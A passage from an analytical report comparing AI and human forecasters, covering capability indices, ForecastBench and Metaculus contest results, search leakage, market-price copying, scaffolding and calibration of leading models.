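where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Bo and colleagues used a similar kind of model to separate a forecaster's skill from a question's difficulty.

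Ho and colleagues fitted their capability scale to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI research papers, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it uses "the maximum score achieved by the model" on each benchmark, whatever the settings. These numbers are not IQs or comparisons with a human average of 100.

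On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

### One factor or several?

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate much more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, whereas the average correlation between human tests is about 0.30. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores, compared with 40% for people. The figure for models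 is rough because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

The factor also stays much the same when the tests change, as the human one does. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between Epoch's index and another that uses a different set of benchmarks. So a client loses little by using whichever index is easier to get.

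*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models like people taking mental tests, with benchmarks as the tests. But researchers disagree about how many factors underlie models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one. Epoch AI's analysis found a borderline second factor, which it calls "Claudiness" because Claude models score highest on it. These models are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

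The general factor may also have a different cause in models than in people. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or many unrelated abilities that all improve because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A single ability would make each new generation of models better at forecasting without any special effort, but if the abilities are unrelated, forecasting would lag behind unless developers worked on it or on something close to it. The cause of the human factor is also unknown, but people, unlike models, are not designed to do well on tests.

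Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training and checking whether the results still follow general capability. Live forecasting questions come fairly close to such a test.

### What ForecastBench measures

Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using data series such as US economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia tables and counts of protests and riots. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent monthly average. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

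Dataset questions resolve after seven days to ten years, according to Karger and colleagues. Market questions may stay open for a long time, so until one resolves, the benchmark scores a forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. The overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores, each on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, after the adjustment for difficulty.

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without news, tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows all three, and it gives models the market price on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on these questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and that the model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), a critic of the benchmark, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had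 tested by August 2026 reliably beat the price they had seen. A good tournament score on market questions is therefore mostly evidence that a system uses the market sensibly, and the baseline leaderboard is a better guide to the model's own ability.

In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared the Brier scores of 17 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was −0.68, and models rated 100 points higher had Brier scores about 0.03 lower on average. Brier scores had almost the same correlation (−0.67) with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and were about 0.028 lower for each tenfold increase in compute. The correlation with compute was barely statistically significant, and its p-value of 0.046 implies that it was calculated from only about nine models.

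The best models have improved steadily since. Bastani and colleagues put the gain at about 0.016 points a year, from 0.131 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). On market questions given without prices, which models could otherwise copy, the gain was 0.036 points a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, early 2026) reported a similar overall gain of 0.015 points in a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20. By July the institute that runs the benchmark judged that the best systems had "likely reached parity with superforecasters".

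A gain of 0.016 on 50 questions would be within the margin of error in FutureSearch's comparison. A client who tested last year's model against this year's on so few questions might well see no difference, or see the older model score better.

### Capability and forecasting accuracy in 2026

The latest analysis, in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with three tests of real-world forecasting. One is FutureEval, a leaderboard for which Metaculus uses a fixed prompt to ask models most of its open questions. Another, Prophet Arena, scores forecasts of more than 1,300 events from the prediction market Kalshi.

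| Forecasting test | Models | Rank correlation with general capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

These correlations are similar to those between the index and its own components, which range from 0.46 to 0.96 with a median of 0.90, according to Epoch AI. This is some evidence that forecasting improves with general capability, much as other AI abilities do.

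The low correlation for ForecastBench is partly due to which models it covers. Six of the eight most capable models in the study had no ForecastBench score yet. On the 14 models that appear in both ForecastBench and FutureEval, the correlation was 0.73 for ForecastBench and 0.80 for FutureEval, and the difference could easily be chance. The paper's June version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), gives 0.68 for ForecastBench across 23 models. ForecastBench scores are also close together. The 17 models ranged only from 54.6% to 61.1%, on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50%, so small errors can change their ranking.

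### Sixty-five bots and one prompt

Models are easier to compare when they all do the task in the same way. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes a contest that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot generally searched for news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. The 297 scored questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

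The scores below compare each bot with the other 64. They use the logarithm of the probability that a bot gave to what happened, and zero is average. The table lists the top five bots, along with three that ran without extra reasoning time.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
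| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, standard | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, took the top places, but their order doesn't follow their release dates. GPT-5.1 scored 2.7 points higher than its successor, GPT-5.2. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 61.6% instead of 60%. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, and GPT-5.1's score, the highest of 65, is probably partly due to luck, so the gap is no reason to prefer the older model. The result shows that 297 questions are too few to rank models of similar ability.

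Reasoning time made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight cases. If extra reasoning had no effect and the eight results were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries, but the results aren't fully independent because the models answered the same questions. For GPT-5.1 the gap was 6.8 points, more than the gap between first and twelfth place. Since the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's best result, a client who runs a highly rated model on its standard setting may get much less accurate forecasts than they would expect from its rating.

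The best of the 65 in-house bots finished 18th of 173 in the full tournament, where outside developers entered bots with their own scaffolds (the software that searches for news, splits up questions and combines forecasts). After the previous season, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference "when everyone is using frontier models". But outside developers could switch to newer models during the season, while the in-house bots kept the same ones. Of the ten best outside bots whose makers answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, so their lead may come partly from a better model.

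### Predicting people's answers to a survey

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested a quite different kind of forecast, in which a model received a person's earlier survey answers and had to predict one of their answers from 2019. The answers came from a study that has interviewed the same Americans six times since 1986 about their health, relationships and circumstances. The 35 models were base models, which are trained to predict text and haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The largest had 70 billion parameters.

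General benchmark performance explained 60% of the differences between models in this task, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. The correlations with particular abilities, leaving out the minus signs, were:

| Ability | Correlation with forecasting |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.43 |
| General knowledge (harder test) | 0.36 |
| Following instructions | 0.34 |
| Programming | 0.10 |
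| Multi-step reasoning | 0.04 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 60%. If no benchmark correlates above 0.43 with forecasting, a weighted sum of the study's 14 benchmarks should correlate at only about 0.55. Perhaps the two sets of figures cover different models. The order of the abilities is still plausible, since predicting someone's next answer depends more on knowing what is typical of people than on a long chain of logic. That order is also a reason to be cautious about choosing a forecaster for its coding results. But the Metaculus bots improved with more reasoning time, so the weak result for multi-step reasoning may not carry over to questions about world events.

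Progress on this task was slow. The best model predicted 65% of answers correctly, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much training compute. Their estimate leaves out gains from post-training, search and other tools, which account for much of the recent progress elsewhere.

### Why the correlation looks so high

General capability has a correlation of 0.89 with forecasting accuracy across AI models, while the correlation between intelligence and accuracy in people is probably 0.3 to 0.4. Models differ far more in capability than people do in intelligence, which raises the correlation, so the gap doesn't show that capability matters more for AI forecasters. Psychologists compare IQs among people of the same age, but a list of models mixes several generations. If a forecasting tournament admitted ten-year-olds, raw test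 scores would predict accuracy much better, but they would be no more useful for choosing between two adults. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmark scores correlate more strongly with one another when the models span a wide range of release dates.

Comparing only leading models weakens the correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy enough to change a client's decision. Capability scores have a standard deviation of about 9 points among the 18 models on FutureEval, but only about 3 among the eight most capable models that Lee and colleagues studied. Adjusting for this narrower spread, by applying the range-restriction formula in reverse, lowers the correlation from 0.89 to about 0.55 on FutureEval and from 0.62 to about 0.31 on ForecastBench. The more capable of two leading models would then be the better forecaster about 69% of the time on FutureEval's figures and 60% on ForecastBench's,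 down from 85% and 71%. These estimates assume that an extra point of capability helps as much at the top as lower down, which nobody has established.

Newer models also have newer training data. On ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard, where models get no news, a model trained on text about last month's election has an advantage over one whose training data ended two years earlier. The newer data makes it a better forecaster today, but not necessarily better at weighing evidence. Metaculus reduced this problem by giving its bots a news search.

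Lee and colleagues avoided it almost completely by asking 24 models about simulated worlds. They used two computer games, open-source versions of SimCity and Civilization, and a model of an epidemic. They paused each world, described it to the models and asked what would happen next. They then ran the world forward many times, usually 1,000, to find the true probabilities. General capability had a correlation of 0.86 with a combined forecasting score, so newer data can't be the main reason why more capable models forecast better. (It may still help a little, because the more capable models also knew more about the rules of SimCity.)

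The relationship was much stronger in the city game (0.75 to 0.82) than in the Civilization game (0.18 to 0.59). *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models do worse on some questions, including some forecasts of growth. Individual ranks were also unstable. Claude Fable had the highest capability score but came fifth in the simulated worlds, while o3 was 11th in capability and came sixth. Changing the prompt moved some models by up to 13 places.

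A client can therefore rely on general capability to identify the better forecaster only when the gap between two models is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for example, are 20 points apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, the more capable of two models with that gap should be the better forecaster at least 94% of the time, whether the true correlation is FutureEval's or ForecastBench's. With a gap of 2 points, the figure is only 56 to 62%. Even that may be too high, since *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

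## Comparing AI systems with the best human forecasters

A capability score can help a client choose between two models, but finding out whether either one forecasts as well as a good human forecaster requires a contest in which humans and AI systems answer the same live questions. Professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems in such a contest in mid-2025, but by 2026 the gap was too small to measure. Each of those AI systems combines a model with a scaffold, so its performance is only partly due to the model.

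### The Metaculus contests

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten "Pro Forecasters", whom it selects for their excellent records on its site. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the head-to-head score, which is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. At zero the teams are level, and below zero the Pros are ahead. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%. If the event happens, the bots score −15. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%, so the bots score 29.

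The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots effectively assigned to the actual outcome when the Pros assigned it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
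| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figure with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The interval in the table follows from that p-value. Metaculus reports no comparison with the Pros for autumn 2025, so nobody knows whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

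The design is fair in most respects. Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on questions that the Pros don't answer, so luck on those questions doesn't raise the team's score in the comparison. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros have three days for each question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes of that period, so they have slightly more recent news but much less time to think.

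In spring the Pros scored higher than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were almost equal because the bots won by larger margins. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But a team can win most questions and still forecast worse. Suppose each event has a true chance of 90%, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 85%. The first scores higher on nine questions out of ten but averages about one point per question lower, because the penalty on the tenth is so large.

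### How many questions would settle it

The spring interval extends 3.62 points either way. Dividing that by 1.98, the multiplier for a 95% interval with this many questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying by √99, for the 99 questions, gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a contest needs about

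(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / d²

questions. For a gap of 1.25 points that is roughly 1,650 (using the unrounded spread). Metaculus would need about 17 seasons, or more than five years, and the bots that started the comparison would be obsolete long before the end.

| True gap in points | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 26 |
| 5 | 57% | 103 |
| 2.5 | 58.5% | 410 |
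| 1.25 | 59.3% | 1,650 |
| 0.26 | 59.8% | 38,000 |

Even these numbers may be too low. The summer interval is wider than the spring one. If the summer contest also had about 100 questions, the spread was about 31 points, so confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 4,800 questions.

A contest of this size can still rule out large gaps. Weighting the two 2026 results by their precision gives a combined score of −1.0, with an interval from about −4 to 2. So the bot team is unlikely to be worse than the Pros by more than the difference between a 60% forecast and a 57.6% forecast. Few decisions depend on a difference that small, and cost and speed matter more to most clients who need short-range forecasts.

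The spring interval is also narrower. The same calculation for mid-2025 gives a spread of about 42 points per question, more than twice the spring figure, so by 2026 the bots were also disagreeing with the Pros much less on individual questions.

### Individual rankings and the Metaculus Cup

People looked stronger when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and Preseen-Atlas, another bot, came 11th, ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. Wilson reports that in summer the Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten. By then the number of bots had grown from 173 to 274, which made it more likely that at least one would rank near the top by luck.

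These rankings use total points, so a bot that skips questions ranks lower even if its forecasts are good. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score beat those of six of the ten Pros, but with so few questions, its true skill could place it almost anywhere among them.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes it as a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, such as who will win the next election in Nepal. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported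 in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has some interest in bots doing well, describes these Cups as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. The sample-size formula supports his view, because even with the small spread of the spring team contest, 50 questions would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more, and individuals' scores vary more than teams' scores.

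A bot's percentile rank in an open contest can also overstate its skill, because most entrants answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's single-prompt bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and other research. A client who hears that an AI "beat 97% of forecasters" should ask how many of them answered most of the questions.

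### The parity claim on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed parity between AI systems and superforecasters, based on tests of each system against the median superforecaster forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

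The institute found that AI systems were further ahead on questions that a program generates from data series. On its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters. This is unsurprising because software is good at looking up a series and calculating how often it rises. On questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters.

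This came a little earlier than expected. In October 2025 the institute had extrapolated the trend and estimated that parity would come in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison still date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters usually work. The Good Judgment Project's experiments with teams give this complaint some support.

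The published scores are also easy to misread when the superforecaster baseline is out of date. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed more than 423,000 of the benchmark's forecasts and explains why. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1003 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This advantage of 0.0173 is fixed, but the benchmark subtracts it from the market's average error over all questions so far and publishes the result as a Brier Index. That average rose by more than a third between April and August 2026 because newer questions were harder, so the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though they made no new forecasts. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore make the AI look much worse than it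 was.

Differences in the questions could also have favoured one side, since forecasters tend to gain more on the market when its price is near 50%. Dominus adjusted for this and found that the superforecasters' advantage rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The sample is a bigger problem, because half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on those 57 questions.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, with updated questions and a format in which forecasters give quantiles. On 19 November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, was still citing the July result as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. The Metaculus contests are the better answer to this objection, since their human forecasts are new each season and the Pros can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited those contests in July, noting that the Pros had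 won every one "by a large margin". That was true of the results then available, but the spring report, which Wilson published in September, put the margin at 1.25 points.

The Metaculus questions are all short-range, and forecasters get little chance to update, so the contests don't test the value of long-term human teamwork. They also compare AI systems working alone with people who may be using AI, which is a harder test for the bots than competing against unaided people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28%, and notes that the Pros use such models too.

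Good Judgment's counterexample comes from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment notes that its superforecasters gave a cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, close to a perfect score of 0. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers about 14 decisions, far too few to establish a general advantage.

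### Lucky winners among hundreds of entries

Even if none of ForecastBench's 527 entries had any skill beyond reading the market price, some would appear to beat that price by chance, and the best entry's apparent advantage would be mostly luck.

Dominus checked for this by comparing each of the 527 entries with the market price on its market questions. Before correcting for the number of tests, 437 were clearly worse than the price. The other 90 might have been about as good as the price, and chance alone should make about two of them (2.5%) look significantly better. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, but neither was reliably better after the correction for 527 tests.

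Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be exempt from the correction, because other people had named them before he ran his analysis. Without it, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the beginning. The institute named Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard, largely due to the same forecasts that Dominus then tested. Its p-value is therefore too low, and measuring by how much would require new questions.

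Metaculus handles the problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing it with the Pros on another. A client can apply a similar check to any impressive record by asking how the system has performed since someone singled it out.

### Answers leaking through search

Until 2026, most claims that AI matched superforecasters came from tests on past questions, where a system may find the answer instead of predicting it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not replicate on a different set of questions.

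*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful of these tests, using a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 past ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters. When a system is tested on past questions, its web searches may reveal the answers. The paper gives the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article stating that it did, even if the search tool is told to exclude anything published after the forecast date, because web pages often carry wrong dates or are edited later.

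The researchers used another model to look for leaks, checked 502 of its classifications by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something about the answer. A system reads many results for each question. If it reads 20 and leaks are independent, it retrieves at least one leak on about 28% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain topics, which would lower that figure, and most would presumably reveal only part of the answer. Still, the system led the superforecasters by only 0.0034, and learning the full answer on about 3% of questions would be enough to produce that lead.

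Leakage should therefore make a system do better on past questions than on live ones. Alur and colleagues also ran their system on live markets, where it scored 0.1002 on 64 questions, too few to distinguish it from the market. Without search, its live score was about 3.6 times worse, so search clearly helps even when there are no answers to find. Leakage is a good reason to distrust the older claims, but the 2026 results on Metaculus and ForecastBench come from live questions, so it is a poor reason to dismiss them.

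### Copying the market price

A system on ForecastBench's main leaderboard could do well on market questions by repeating the market price it is given. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had examined how much the top systems do this. In August, Dominus calculated that a system that simply submitted that price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored 70.9 or lower.

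The benchmark also runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. They scored 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price exactly. So nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market, and their own adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse.

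Cassi's score can't come from copying market prices alone. Forecasters see a price that is ten days old, and a system could look up a newer one, but copying the price on the due date would score only 72.3. A system could still start from the price and improve it a little, as some superforecasters did. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

How often a system's forecasts match the market price is weaker evidence. One anonymous entry near the top had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any sensible forecaster will often forecast close to that price.

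Clients mainly need to know how well a system forecasts when it can't see a market price. Alur and colleagues tested this on the 76 market questions in their set by blocking access to the main prediction-market sites.

| What the forecast used | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model and its own searches | 0.085 |
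| Model, its own searches and market price | 0.075 |

The system's forecasts on these questions were more accurate than the market price, which it had not seen. However, these were past questions, so leaked information about the outcomes may have helped it. On 1,610 forecasts across 322 busy markets in politics, economics and technology, the price was more accurate, scoring 0.1106 to the system's 0.1258 (lower is better). Combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. A client with access to a busy market on the exact question should therefore start from its price and treat the AI as a second opinion. Most business questions have no such market, and the scores of systems that saw a price are a poor guide to how well AI will forecast them.

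### How much credit belongs to the scaffold

Metaculus's single-prompt bots used to rank near the top against bots with elaborate scaffolds. One came first in early 2025, and another came second of 96 that spring. The best of them ranked 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, the first season in which none of Metaculus's bots reached the top ten.

The scaffolds that overtook them add research and ways to combine or check the work of several model runs. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several kinds of news search and research in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, filters the news for relevance, and has one model review the reasoning of several others. In the Bridgewater system, several copies of a model research the question separately, and a supervisor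 looks for disagreements and searches for facts to settle them. Alur and colleagues first had a model read all the forecasts and pick a final number, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

The autumn 2025 contest gives the cleanest estimate of what a scaffold adds, because bots that used the same model can be compared. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best bots with scaffolds around GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month to the plain bots' scores, so a good scaffold added about as much as six months to a year of progress in models. This is probably a slight overestimate, since the five best bots of a season have usually had some luck. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems.

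The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much better models helped the bot team catch up with the Pros. The midpoints of the mid-2025 and spring 2026 contests are about nine and a half months apart. Better models should have added eight or nine points in that time, a little less than half of the 19-point improvement. Better scaffolds and luck would have to account for the rest, but the intervals are so wide that the true split could be quite different.

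General capability may still matter. In Metaculus' survey of 58 bot makers from the spring contest, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's score, the highest of any feature. But the result wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Using one of Anthropic's Opus models, also among the most capable, had a correlation of about zero.

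Scaffolds help models in much the same way that teamwork and frequent updating helped people in the Good Judgment Project, by gathering more news, checking facts and averaging out noise. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is speed and capacity, since a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. A bright person could have made the same forecast after finding a translator, but few would have done that for one question among 50. Some of the bots' success therefore comes from thoroughness, which a capability score doesn't measure.

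A client who asks a chatbot for a single quick forecast gets the model without most of this help, and shouldn't expect the accuracy of the systems that matched the Pros. The client can easily make up some of the difference by having the chatbot search for recent news, asking it several times and taking the median. Adding a second good system also helps. In the spring contest, the top bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2. Adding weaker systems lowers accuracy, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

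## Checking whether a model's probabilities match what happens

The Metaculus contests score calibration and discrimination together, so their results don't show whether events to which an AI system assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Strong models are generally better calibrated on future events than weak ones, but leading models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how overconfident they are.

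Calibration matters most when a client stakes a lot on one forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is almost always right. This forecaster can have a much better Brier score than a cautious, perfectly calibrated one, but a client who believes the 100% forecasts will bet everything on them and lose it all the first time one is wrong.

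The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort forecasts into ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and, for each bin, find the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. An error of 0.12 means the stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average.

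### Early findings on factual questions

Researchers first studied calibration on questions that already had answers, such as trivia and exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam. The post-training that turned it into an assistant made its calibration worse.

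In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained models had become less reliable, in that they more often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. This finding concerns when models decline to answer, so it is only weak evidence about the probabilities they state.

Post-training could damage calibration in at least two ways. Nel suggests that human raters prefer answers that sound confident. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, point to training that rewards only correct answers, which penalises a cautious wrong guess as heavily as a confident one. (Text generation shows a similar effect: Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that training models to follow instructions left the largest ones too certain about what to write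 next.)

Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on future events. To answer trivia, the model only has to judge whether it remembers the answer, but next month's election has no result to remember yet, so the model has to judge how often similar outcomes happen.

### KalshiBench

Nel tested calibration on events directly with KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All resolved in October or November 2025, after the stated knowledge cut-offs of the five leading models tested, and 40% resolved "yes". Nel gave the models each question and its description, but no news, and instructed them to be calibrated. They answered yes or no, then gave a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was "yes".

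In the headline result, GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting had a calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nel concluded that more reasoning makes calibration worse. But GPT-5.2 seems to have misread the instructions. It answered "no" to 231 questions, yet it gave only one event a probability below 50%. It probably gave the probability that its own answer was right instead of the probability that the event would happen, so the benchmark scored a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3 show the same problem to a lesser degree.

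A safer measure is each model's average confidence in the answer it chose, minus the share of its answers that were right.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Wrong when over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 28% |
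| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32% |

With 300 questions, luck can easily move a model's share of right answers by five points. Claude's average overconfidence could therefore be chance, but the other models' overconfidence was too large for that. The models were about equally accurate, so a client choosing by accuracy alone could easily have picked one of the most overconfident.

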